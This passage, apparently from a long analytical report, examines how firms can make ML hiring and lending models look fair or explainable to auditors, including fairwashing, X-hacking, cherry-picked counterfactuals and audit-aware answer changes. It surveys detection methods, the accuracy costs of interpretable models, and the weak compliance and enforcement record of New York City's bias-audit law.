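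A provider can also train a surrogate, a simple model that closely imitates the real one, to look fair, and high overall agreement between the two may conceal the difference. An auditor can check the agreement separately for each group. If the surrogate matches the real model for 98% of men but only 85% of women, it may be hiding how the model treats women. An uneven match is not proof of fairwashing, though, because no surrogate is perfect. Researchers have also shown that a determined provider can make standard explanation tools report a biased model as unbiased, and no known defence rules this out in general.

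### Choosing a model for its explanation

A firm can still mislead with an honest explanation if it chose the model to get that explanation. Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) call this X-hacking in their paper *X-Hacking*. On each of 23 public datasets, they trained an ordinary random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, as a baseline. They used SHAP to identify the input that mattered most to the baseline, then searched for more accurate models that did not rank that input among their top three.

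They first ran standard automated software for an hour on each dataset, with accuracy as its only goal. None of the more accurate models demoted the input for about a third of the datasets, while nearly all of them did for a similar share. A search aimed at demoting the input was much faster, finding a suitable model within an hour for 15 of the 23 datasets and in less than six minutes for 14 of those.

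The direction of an effect could also differ between models. Among models that beat the baseline on cardiac disease data, some showed risk falling with height, some showed it rising, and others showed no clear relationship. An analyst could present any of these as the finding of an accurate model.

The results depend on how much the inputs overlap. If postcode and income contain much of the same information, a model can rely on either and still be accurate, so an analyst can move importance from one to the other. If an input contains information that no other input has, a model that ignores it will predict less well. Sharma and colleagues confirmed this with simulated data. They also ran a longer test on the four most important inputs of each dataset, 92 inputs in all. For 20 of these inputs, neither of their search methods produced a suitable model.

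The baseline was fairly easy to beat because the experiment left it at its default settings. Where nearly every better model produced a different explanation from the baseline's, the baseline's may have been the unusual one. If so, reporting it would have been more misleading than replacing it. Sharma and colleagues also calculated SHAP values from small samples, so some changes in ranking may be noise.

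A firm that picks a model this way does use it, and the explanation describes it accurately. Whether anyone benefits depends on what replaces the unwelcome input. A lender could choose a model in which ethnicity appears unimportant because the model now uses postcode as a proxy for it, and might still reject nearly the same people as before. An auditor who looked at the decisions as well as the explanation would notice.

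An auditor with the data could also train many reasonable models and see where the firm's explanation falls among theirs. Sharma and colleagues suggest treating an extreme position as a warning sign. It cannot be more than that, because the firm may have arrived at an unusual model by accident, and the auditor's models may not represent those a competent firm would consider.

### Cherry-picked counterfactuals

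An auditor needs to know what an honest provider would have shown before calling an explanation cherry-picked. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the provider should settle beforehand which models and explanation methods it will use and how it will rank the results. It defines an explanation as cherry-picked if it is not the top-ranked one.

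In one example, a model rejects a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of 25,000 euros. It would have accepted her if she had earned 3,000 euros more and been a man. It would also have accepted her if she had earned 1,000 euros more, had a permanent job and been a year older. If the lender has promised to show the explanation with the fewest changes, showing the second would be cherry-picking. It must show the first, which reveals that the model takes sex into account.

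However, the lender could look at both explanations and then announce a different ranking. A common distance measure, which scales each input and combines the differences, puts the second explanation slightly closer to her actual circumstances. The lender can then show that explanation and appear to have followed a sensible rule. Hinns and colleagues call this omittance, because the provider leaves out the ranking it really used.

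They tested detection on the Adult dataset with a provider that avoided any explanation mentioning sex, marital status or family relationship. The auditor's chances depended on what the provider disclosed:

- With the full code and all random settings, the auditor could rerun the procedure. When the provider claimed to rank by distance, ten explanations were enough to expose it. When it claimed to rank by the number of changes, the first ten showed no discrepancy, but 8 of the first 100 did.
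- Without the random settings, ordinary variation could hide the selection. The researchers made 100 comparisons between restricted and unrestricted explanations, each averaged over 500 people. In 25 of them, the restricted explanations needed fewer changes on average, although the unrestricted search could choose from more options.
- With only the explanations, detection was practically impossible. If the provider may have used any model and any method, no set of explanations can prove that a better one existed.

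The tests mostly used one explanation program, which tries random changes and stops at the first that works. A more thorough program would vary less from run to run, which would make cherry-picking harder to hide. But the choice between programs made a larger difference than the random settings within one, so a provider that can choose its program still has many ways to cherry-pick. Hinns and colleagues conclude that regulators should put more effort into standard, reproducible procedures than into catching cherry-picking afterwards.

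A standard would have to specify what the explanation is for. If a rejected applicant wants a loan, learning that a man would have got it is of little use to her, and a provider could honestly omit that information because she cannot act on it. But she needs it to judge whether the lender discriminated. A single explanation chosen for its practical value will tend to leave out the evidence that matters most in court.

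### What a few hundred queries can establish

An auditor can often only submit cases to a model and record its answers. Even if the provider answers honestly, the number of cases limits what the auditor can learn. With 200 men and 200 women and selection rates near 50%, the 95% margin of error for the gap between them is about 10 percentage points, so an audit of this size can detect a large gap but can't confirm that a gap is small. Reducing the margin to 2 points takes about 4,800 people of each sex.

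Auditors can use fewer queries by choosing them well. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) describes a method for auditing language models that calculates the range of fairness scores consistent with the answers so far and uses the results to select further cases. This helps an auditor who pays for each query, if the answers are genuine.

Auditors can also combine their results. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) simulated 20 auditors testing whether a language model flagged comments about Christians and Muslims as toxic at different rates. When each auditor had a different mix of comments, their estimates varied so widely that many showed the gap in the wrong direction. Adding up all the auditors' counts gave the right answer, but averaging their estimates would not have.

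But pooling lets dishonest auditors distort the result, and two among 22 were enough to make a gap of 23 points look acceptable. Biswas and colleagues limit how many results each auditor can contribute per round and give less weight to auditors whose reports are inconsistent with their earlier ones. With these protections, clearly unfair models never passed, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest. The simulation assumes that dishonest auditors do not coordinate and that the provider cannot recognise an audit query.

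### Audits that the provider can recognise

Regulators often announce their audits, and a provider that knows which queries come from the auditor can change a few answers to pass. Suppose a model selects men 20 percentage points more often than women, the limit is 10 points, and the auditor submits 200 people of each sex. Each changed answer moves one group's rate by half a point, so the provider needs to change only 20 of the 400 answers.

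An auditor has a better chance of noticing altered answers if it already knows something about the right ones. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues analyse an auditor that holds a set of cases with known outcomes. Answers altered to equalise the groups will usually contain more mistakes than the best models make, so an unusually high error rate is suspicious. This works only if the provider does not know what the auditor expects. A provider that does know can look for answers that are both fair and believable, and the researchers prove that it will always find some as long as a fair and plausible model exists.

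In their experiments, a provider could often hide a gap of 10 to 20 points before the error rate revealed it. As they increased the audit from 100 cases to 5,000, the gap that the provider could hide shrank towards zero when the task was to recognise smiling faces in photographs, but not in the other three tests, which involved another facial attribute and two models predicting employment. Altered answers are easier to detect in the smile task because good models make few mistakes on it, whereas they can pass as ordinary errors in predicting employment, where good models make many.

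Hiring and lending resemble the employment task more than the photographs, but an auditor rarely knows how a rejected applicant would have performed in the job or whether a refused borrower would have repaid. The test also fails if the true outcomes are the same for both groups, because in that case altering the answers to look fair does not make them look less accurate.

A second source of data can help here. The auditor can obtain some decisions without identifying itself, for example through the provider's public service, and include the same cases in the official audit. If the provider alters any of those answers, the two sets will not match. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, give a formula for how well this works:

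Probability of detection = 1 − (1 − q · m/n)^k

- n is the number of cases in the audit.
- m is the number of answers that the provider alters.
- k is the number of cases for which the auditor already has a genuine answer.
- q is the probability that the provider fails to recognise such a case.

In the example, the provider alters 20 answers out of 400. If q is 0.8, the auditor has an 18% chance of catching this with five such cases and an 87% chance with 50.

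Godinot and colleagues also propose hiding the audit inside a larger set of cases. The provider must answer, say, 2,000 cases and lock in its answers. The auditor then retrieves a random 400 of them by private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that hides from the provider which ones were chosen. If the provider altered 5% of all 2,000 answers, the average gap would fall to the limit, but it would still fail about half the time because the gap in the auditor's sample could be above the average. With selection rates near 50%, the provider would have to alter almost 9% to pass 95% of the time. An auditor with five known cases would then catch it with a probability of about 30%, instead of 18%.

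Godinot and colleagues report larger benefits. In their tests on credit, criminal-justice and hate-speech data, the probability of detection often about doubled. They assume that the provider alters enough answers to be safe under a cautious formula, but a provider willing to take more risk could alter fewer. When one group was very small, as in the hate-speech data, detection remained unlikely even with 50 known cases, because each altered answer shifts a small group's rate a lot.

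The method is fast and requires no change to the model. Retrieving an answer took about a millisecond from the smallest database tested and less than four seconds from the largest, which held 8 gibibytes. But the method cannot show that the answers came from the model that customers face, so the auditor still needs some genuine decisions for comparison.

### What a company can change after an audit

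A provider may also answer every audit query honestly and change the model afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much room this leaves. In their model, the company may deploy anything that gives the same answers on the audited cases. It can then increase the gap between two groups by at least

(N − B) / s

where B is the number of cases in the audit, s is the size of the larger group, and N is the number of people whose decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap. Those people are the rejected members of the favoured group and the accepted members of the other.

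Suppose there are 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the audited model accepts 500 of each. The company could widen the gap by accepting the 500 rejected men and rejecting the 500 accepted women, so N is 1,000. An auditor who checks 400 people can protect at most 400 of those decisions, which leaves 600. The company can then widen the gap from zero to 60 points without contradicting any audited answer. That is the auditor's best case, in which the auditor checks only people whose decisions the company would want to reverse. A random sample of 400 would include about 200 such people, and the gap could reach about 80 points.

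An auditor who concentrates the sample on the most vulnerable decisions gets the best protection against manipulation, but may get a poor estimate of the model's overall fairness. Verma and colleagues show that also requiring the sample to be representative can make manipulation easier for the company.

These figures describe a company that wants to be as unfair as possible and does not care about accuracy. Few firms would reject half their suitable candidates to achieve that. The calculation also assumes the company can use a model complex enough to memorise the audited answers and behave differently everywhere else. In experiments with logistic regression and neural networks, the increases were smaller than the formula implies, and larger audits reduced them further. The calculation still weakens the case for relying on a test before deployment. Gillis and colleagues favoured such a test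 because an algorithm is a fixed object, but it is fixed only if someone makes sure the firm deploys the version the auditor saw.

Cryptographic proofs could provide that assurance. A provider would first publish a commitment, which ties it to one model without revealing the model. It could then attach a zero-knowledge proof to each answer, showing that the committed model produced the answer but disclosing nothing else about the model. If the provider also attached such proofs to real decisions, it could not switch models after the audit without detection. Godinot and colleagues describe how researchers have designed proofs that a firm trained a decision tree fairly and that a system is fair on the data it receives in use.

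These methods require the provider to cooperate, and they may need much more computing power. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues describe them as more intrusive and technically restrictive than ordinary queries, and as not yet adopted. A proof also covers only the calculation. If a firm proves that its model is fair on a set of applicants it selected itself, the proof may be valid even though the sample is misleading.

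None of these experiments observed a firm responding to a real rule. The researchers chose public datasets, played the part of the provider and often assumed that it wanted to deceive. Sharma and colleagues state that they have no evidence of X-hacking in actual use. The interviews about disagreeing explanations come closest to everyday practice and show that practitioners can often choose among explanations but have no principled way to do so. Simulations cannot show how often firms use that freedom to make a system look better than it is.

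## Studies of what explanation requirements cost in accuracy and profit

A firm can avoid many disputes over explanations by using a model simple enough for people to read. The simple model may be less accurate or less profitable, and several researchers have tried to measure by how much. Legislators may decide that decisions people can check are worth some lost accuracy, so the loss is not in itself a distortion. But its size matters for Goodhart's law, because a firm that only pretends to comply avoids roughly that much loss.

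### A test on credit-card borrowers

Blattner and colleagues tested their targeted explanations on about 300,000 credit-bureau files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. They trained models on 80% of the files to predict who would repay over the next two years. The lender's preferred model used 518 variables and consisted of boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it. The regulator wanted similar average scores for minority and non-minority borrowers. The explanation, again a linear regression, covered five variables, and its weights had to match those of the regulator's preferred model.

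The table shows results on the remaining files if the lender approves everyone whose predicted chance of repayment is at least 85%. Both gaps are in percentage points and favour non-minority borrowers. The last column, calculated from the reported errors, is the share of the variation in repayment that the model explains.

| Model | Gap in approval rates | Gap in average scores | Variation explained |
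|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, no constraint | 4.5 | 10.1 | 28% |
| Boosted trees, general explanation | 0.9 | 4.6 | 21% |
| Boosted trees, targeted explanation | 0.0 | 4.0 | 21% |
| Five-variable model, lender's choice | 1.8 | 6.2 | 15% |
| Five-variable model, regulator's choice | 1.0 | 3.5 | 12% |

According to the paper's introduction, a simple model reduces the approval gap by only 1.0 point, but in the results table the gap falls to 1.8 points, or to 1.0 if the regulator chooses the weights. The simple model is therefore fairer than the introduction suggests, though it still predicts much worse than the constrained boosted trees.

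Blattner and colleagues describe the loss of predictive power from the constraints as small. That seems generous, because the constrained models explain about a quarter less of the variation than the lender's own model did. A model that used only a commercial credit score predicted as well as the one with the targeted explanation. However, most of the loss comes from pursuing fairness rather than from requiring an explanation. A regulator with full control over the boosted trees would have given up even more accuracy, choosing a model that explained only 17% of the variation.

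The targeted explanation also removes the approval gap but leaves a 4-point gap in scores. Lenders may use scores to set credit terms too, so an auditor who checked only approvals would overestimate how much had changed.

In a second test, the regulator was worried about a recession. Blattner and colleagues added 50,000 people whom lenders had recently rejected and assumed that all of them would repay in good times and default in a recession. The targeted explanation reduced the model's error in a recession by about 13% but raised its error in good times by about a third. Under the weights they give the lender, the lender would have been better off with a simple model it chose itself, but not with the simple model the regulator would have imposed.

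Everyone in the main sample already had a card, so the fairness results are weak evidence about applicants whom lenders turn away. The researchers themselves also adjusted the models, so lenders had no chance to look for a way around the constraint.

### Whether interpretable models predict worse

*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review of the field, gives the conventional view that more accurate models tend to be harder to interpret. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, disagrees. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argued that people making high-stakes decisions should use models that are interpretable from the start instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which she co-wrote, called the choice between an accurate black box and a less accurate interpretable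 model a false one. It found that most methods predict about equally well on tabular data, which is data in rows and columns, such as loan records. It also pointed out that benchmarks use fixed data, whereas in practice an analyst can clean the data after seeing a model's results.

The lending study partly supports her. A linear model using all 518 variables explained 26% of the variation, compared with 28% for boosted trees and 15% for the lender's five-variable model. The five-variable model therefore explained less mainly because it left out variables, and only slightly because it used a formula instead of trees.

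Much of the recent evidence concerns generalised additive models, which calculate a separate contribution from each input and add them up, so an analyst can plot each contribution as a curve. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, cite a new generation of these models as a reason to doubt that interpretable models must predict worse. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds them competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets, but weaker where outcomes depend mainly on complicated combinations of inputs. For example, a large debt may be a much greater risk for someone without a steady job than for someone with one, but a basic additive model must penalise it equally in both cases.

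Researchers have also made opaque models easier to inspect. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a modified neural network that bases each prediction on a weighted average of past outcomes and reveals the weights. It was 82.88% accurate across 55 datasets, within 0.2% of the original network. But a neural network still computes how closely each past case resembles the new one, so a rejected loan applicant could learn that the model had compared her with 40 people who defaulted without learning why it rated them as similar.

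Other results support the conventional view that interpretable models are less accurate. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network designed to be interpretable. It beat standard interpretable models on nearly every dataset tested and came close to the accuracy of opaque models, so the accuracy that standard interpretable models lose may be recoverable. *The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring* (2025) reports that combinations of decision trees predict better than logistic regression, the traditional method in credit scoring, which leaves lenders with a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

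*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews two attempts to measure the trade-off directly. In the first, opaque models were more accurate than interpretable ones on 16 drug-research tasks, but the difference was limited. The second, on real policy problems, found no direct trade-off, but also found that supposedly interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain.

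Explanation requirements may also increase a firm's computing time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce very compact models took significantly longer to train.

Rudin's claim therefore holds fairly well for tabular data if the model may use many inputs. It is weaker if the model must be short enough to explain in full to a customer such as a rejected borrower, who, unlike a regulator, could not work with 518 weights.

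### The price of a one-sentence policy

Zhang (2025), in *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*, estimated what a firm would lose if it had to state its whole targeting policy in one sentence. The data came from an electronics retailer that mailed a $10 coupon to a random half of 176,961 customers before December 2003. Because the half was random, Zhang could estimate how much any mailing policy would have earned that month. The policies could draw on about 150 facts about each customer's past purchases. Zhang developed them on 80% of the customers and tested them on the rest.

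Mailing everyone would have earned $2.42 per customer, and a neural network that chose whom to mail would have earned $3.03. The best three-clause rule would have earned $2.80. It selected customers who had bought a lot at Christmas over the past two years but had not spent much in spring, plus anyone who had spent little during the previous year's holiday promotion. The rule earns 23 cents less per customer than the neural network, or 7.5% of profit. For a firm with 10 million customers, that is $2.3 million a month.

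The difference between the two policies is not statistically significant. If their errors were independent, the 95% interval would run from a gain of about 50 cents per customer to a loss of about 90. Zhang also compared the rule with whichever of four opaque methods earned the most on the test customers, so some of the network's lead may be luck, as with the fairest-looking of 20 hiring tools. The rule earned slightly more than two of the other three opaque methods.

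Zhang also trained the network first and then found the three-clause rule that best imitated it. That rule earned only $2.59. An imitation can copy the network's mistakes, though this one also had less data to learn from. A firm that wants a simple rule should probably learn it directly from the data.

Zhang compared the $2.3 million in lost profit with a GDPR fine of about $20 million, assuming a 10% chance of having to pay it. The expected fine is about $2 million, so the firm would do better to keep its network. Over a year of monthly promotions, the lost profit would be $27.6 million, giving the firm even more reason to ignore the law. The example is somewhat artificial, though, because the GDPR's restriction on automated decisions probably doesn't cover something as trivial as a $10 coupon.

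### Why a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere

A firm that keeps its complex model and describes it with a simpler one cannot get a perfect match. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves this using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given behaviour. If the shortest program for a lender's model is a million bits long, a 10,000-bit explanation must give a different answer from the model for at least one possible applicant. Otherwise, the explanation would itself be a shorter program for the model.

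The theorem sets no minimum number of applicants for whom an explanation must fail, so an explanation that fails for one in a billion would satisfy it. It also allows some large models to have short, exact explanations. For example, a network with millions of weights may have learned only to check whether income exceeds debts.

Rao also shows how quickly explanations can grow with the number of inputs. One way to describe a smooth model is to divide each input into 10 bands and give one answer for each combination of bands. This takes 10 answers for a model with one input and 10 billion for a model with ten. An explanation of a single decision can be much shorter, because it only has to be right for cases close to that applicant's. Regulation B requires reasons of this kind, so the theorem does not rule out compliance.

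Rao concludes that no regulator can have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error all at once. This is convincing if even one wrong case is too many, as it might be in a safety-critical system. A regulator that accepts 99% agreement between the explanation and the model may be able to get all three for many models. But as with any surrogate, the explanation may still be wrong about how the model treats one small group, because those cases can fall within the remaining 1%.

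### What people in finance would give up

For *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2025), Evite, Svetlova and Bucur interviewed 20 people who work with AI in finance, mostly at European institutions, between April and November 2025. They asked each person to rank accuracy, compliance, ease of understanding, cost and speed, and to explain the ranking. The interviewees generally treated accuracy and compliance as conditions a system had to meet before anything else mattered. Several ranked compliance low because they took it for granted. Some were willing to give up a little accuracy for a model they could explain.

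Two others, both employees of one bank, said they had no choice because European supervisors did not allow black-box models in decision-making. A developer at another bank described a project in Asia, where supervision was lighter, that scored customers using data such as app logins and cash-machine visits. He said it had expanded the bank's credit-card base by 40%. If he is right, strict rules may keep some borrowers from getting credit as well as reduce banks' profits. But the study has no comparison with an interpretable model using the same data, which might have done nearly as well.

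The same developer found that business staff could not follow charts of SHAP values, so he sorted the effects into categories such as "linear" and "inverse". Another interviewee used a language model to describe SHAP values in plain words, and a third warned that such text might have little to do with the actual input. An explanation can therefore become less faithful to the model even when everyone involved is trying to help. Evite and colleagues acknowledge that they could not verify these accounts and that interviewees may have left out abandoned projects.

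### When a cost becomes a distortion

A retailer that adopts Zhang's three-clause rule may lose 23 cents per customer, but customers get a true account of how it decides. If it publishes the rule but secretly continues to use the network, it avoids that loss, and the published rule misstates its decision for about 24% of customers, the rate at which the two policies disagreed in the training data. The network would mail only about a third of the customers whom the rule would mail, so someone who changed her shopping habits to qualify would often get no mailing. Yet an outsider who looked only at profits would think a retailer that followed its published rule was doing worse.

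A harder case to judge is a lender that drops a useful variable because it would look bad in a refusal letter. The letters describe the new model correctly, so if the law exists only to help applicants understand decisions, the loss of accuracy is legitimate. If the law is also meant to improve lending, the change is a distortion, because the letters look better while some people who would have repaid are refused loans.

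Evite and colleagues suggest that regulators could require firms to document how they balance accuracy, compliance and ease of understanding, and to justify that balance in advance. This would help show whether a lender had weighed the loss before accepting it, although the lender could also write the justification to fit a choice it had already made.

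## The record of New York City's hiring bias audits

Employers in New York City have had to publish bias audits of their hiring tools since July 2023. The published audits provide evidence of how firms respond to a real rule, which the experiments on public datasets could not. But nobody measured the tools before the law took effect, so researchers can learn what employers published more easily than whether their hiring became fairer.

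### What the law leaves to employers

An audit summary under Local Law 144 must give an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. The summary must also state how many applicants the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, says it does not require employers to stop using a tool whose audit shows unequal results, although other discrimination laws still apply.

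Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), lists three conditions, any one of which is enough: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, the law covers a tool if its score has a weight of 40% and an interview and a CV have 30% each. If the employer changes the weights to 35% for the score, 35% for the interview and 30% for the CV, the score no longer outweighs every other criterion. The employer can then stop publishing audits while using the same tool in almost the same way, and no one outside the company can see the weights.

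Employers also have some choice of data. An audit can use records of real applicants, and the auditor may pool them across jobs and firms that use the same tool, which can hide a disparity. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 white applicants and 25 of 100 Black applicants for one job, then 25 of 100 white applicants and 50 of 100 Black applicants for another. The lower selection rate divided by the higher is 0.5 for each job, but 1 when the jobs are pooled. According to Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, a Stanford study found that tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

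If a tool only scores people, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but few employers interview half their applicants. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, and the average woman scores a fifth of a standard deviation lower than the average man. About 540 men and 460 women will score above the median, so the ratio of women's rate to men's is 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 200, about 117 will be men and 83 women, and the ratio falls to 0.71. The employer can publish 0.85 without manipulating anything, because the city's rules require the calculation based on the median.

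### The search for audits

About two months after the law took effect, Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, found published results from only five companies. In a larger search that autumn, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students at Cornell University look for audits and candidate notices from 391 employers. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a dedicated job seeker might. The search and a follow-up survey of the employers found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

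That is 5%, but the other 95% were not necessarily breaking the law. Wright and colleagues list seven situations in which a searcher would find nothing.

| The employer's situation | Is it breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It does not use an automated hiring tool | No |
| It uses one but has not heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
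| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using a covered tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It notifies candidates by email or post | No, though this explains only a missing notice |
| It posted the documents where few people would look | Possibly, since the law requires a conspicuous place |

Wright and colleagues call this null compliance, a term that describes what the public can know and does not accuse any employer. Researchers can count the employers that comply, but they cannot calculate a rate of non-compliance without knowing how many employers use covered tools.

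The survey gives some idea of how employers use their discretion. Of the 26 that completed it, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. Another employer, whose audit the students found, argued in a long disclaimer above it that the law did not cover its tool. Some firms may therefore publish audits the law does not require, which makes it even harder to tell how many tools are covered.

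The sample consisted mainly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops, warehouses or restaurants. Wright and colleagues also searched only a few months after the law took effect, when some employers may still have been arranging audits.

They recommend that such laws cover any tool that produces a score or ranking from applicants' data, regardless of how much weight the employer gives it. This would remove the easiest way to avoid the law, but it would also remove one good effect of the present definition, which gives employers a reason to rely less on the score.

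### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues tried to collect every audit published from July 2023 to early November 2024. The city keeps no central register, so they spent hundreds of hours searching the websites of employers, vendors and auditors. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job.

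The reports included audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500. Gerchick and colleagues compare this with an industry report that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software. Many audits are probably missing, but the difference between the two figures does not measure how many, because some tracking software does not score applicants and some of the companies may not use it to make decisions about jobs in the city.

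About 75% of the reports used records of real applicants, and 16% used "test data", which the rules allow when an employer has too few real records for a statistically significant audit. Gerchick and colleagues could not tell which kind the remaining 9% used. The rules define test data only as data that are not historical. At least one auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores put about half of every large group above the median, so the impact ratios will be close to 1 regardless of how the real tool treats people. In another audit, the test data produced the same selection rate for every group.

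Auditors also calculated the ratio in different ways. The law requires them to divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should exceed 1. But 54% of the audits contained at least one that did, because the auditor had divided by the rate of a group that was not the most selected. Suppose three groups have selection rates of 60%, 50% and 42%. The third group's ratio is 0.70 if the auditor divides by the highest rate and 0.84 if the auditor divides by the second highest. Most of the audits with ratios above 1 came from one firm, whose way of aggregating data sometimes produced them, so they may reflect a technical preference more than a wish to flatter clients.

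Four employers that used the same vendor's tools appeared to have posted some of the same results. Pooled data could explain this, but a job seeker reading one of these reports could not tell how much of it concerned the employer she was applying to. The reports seldom stated how much access the auditor had to the tool, and the law does not require any particular level. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should at least be able to submit their own test cases and see the tool's outputs. An auditor who receives only a table of past results has to rely on whoever compiled it to have done so accurately.

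Some firms made claims about audits that went well beyond the evidence. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that "any biases" did not influence its screening, but the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it did not know the race or sex of most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool in any respect.

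### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

Many applicants decline to state their race or sex, and auditors leave them out of the ratios. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' details were missing, and in several audits there were far more applicants with missing details than with known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference these people could make. If a group has n known applicants, s of whom the tool selected, and x more applicants are of unknown group, its true selection rate must lie in this range:

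s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

A group's selection rate would be lowest if all the applicants whose group is unknown belonged to it and the tool rejected them all, and highest if the tool selected them all instead. Dividing these two rates by the top group's selection rate gives the range for the impact ratio.

Suppose the tool selected 40 of the 100 applicants known to belong to a group, the group of another 50 applicants is unknown, and the top group's selection rate is 0.5. The published ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule. But if all 50 belong to the group and none were selected, its true rate is 40/150, or 0.27. If all 50 belong to it and all were selected, the rate is 90/150, or 0.6. The true ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2, and at any ratio above 1 the group would have done better than the supposed top group.

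In the audits that disclosed how many applicants' groups were unknown, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 by this calculation. Gerchick and colleagues accept that these applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. In the example, if 25 of the 50 unknown applicants belong to the group, its ratio must lie between 0.64 and 1.04.

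The 28% figure is the share of ratios that could fall below 0.8 in the worst case, in which the tool rejected every unknown applicant assigned to the group. It is not an estimate of how many do. But the calculation also holds the top group's rate fixed, and some of the missing people could belong to that group and change its rate.

The law only requires auditors to report the number of unknown applicants. Auditors could easily narrow the range by also reporting how many of them the tool selected, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. If the tool selected 20 of the 50, the group's ratio is lowest when the 30 rejected applicants belong to the group and the 20 selected ones do not. The group's selection rate is then 40/130 and its ratio is 0.62. In the opposite case, the rate is 60/120 and the ratio reaches its maximum of 1. The range shrinks from 0.53–1.2 to 0.62–1 without anyone having to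 state their race.

### Why most ratios pass but half the audits contain a low one

In the earlier sample, Wright and colleagues report that 96% of the published results were above 0.8, but they also write that only nine of 386 ratios were below it, which would make the share about 98%. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. These findings give opposite impressions of the tools' fairness, but they could both be true of the same audits, because an audit counts toward the 53% even if only one of its ratios is below 0.8.

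A complete audit contains 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for the combinations. If each ratio independently had a 4% chance of being below 0.8, the share of audits with at least one low ratio would be 1 − 0.96²³, or 61%. If the chance were instead nine in 386, the share would be 42%. The observed 53% falls between the two. The calculation is rough because low ratios tend to occur together. A tool that selects few Asian applicants, for example, will probably have low ratios for Asian men and Asian women too. The later sample also covered another year of audits.

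Some low ratios are probably due to chance. A group of 20 applicants with a true selection rate of 50%, the same as the top group's, has a 13% chance of a ratio below 0.8. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found were for racial groups or for combinations of race and sex, which tend to be smaller than the groups for sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a group of non-white applicants was selected at less than four-fifths the rate of a white group. The rest showed no clear pattern.

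Employers may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids some meaningless ratios, but it also removed 20% of the ratios in Wright and colleagues' sample, mostly those for Indigenous groups. A tool could disadvantage applicants from an excluded group for years without affecting any published figure.

### Enforcement since 2023

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. According to DLA Piper, the department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. These are not proven violations, and several may concern the same company. But the department had not used its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office, so it probably missed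 problems at other companies too.

The department relied on complaints to find violations, and the local news site Hoodline (2026) reports that the department received only two complaints about hiring tools during the review period. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about such tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Candidates also rarely know that a tool has scored them or that an audit should exist. Someone who saw only the department's figures, two complaints and one problem in two years, could have concluded that nearly every employer was complying.

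The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It agreed to route complaints properly, train its staff and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. Demonstrations could help it decide whether the law covers a tool, because a regulator that watches recruiters at work can judge how much they rely on the score. DCWP's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* still lists the rule that took effect in July 2023 as the adopted rule.

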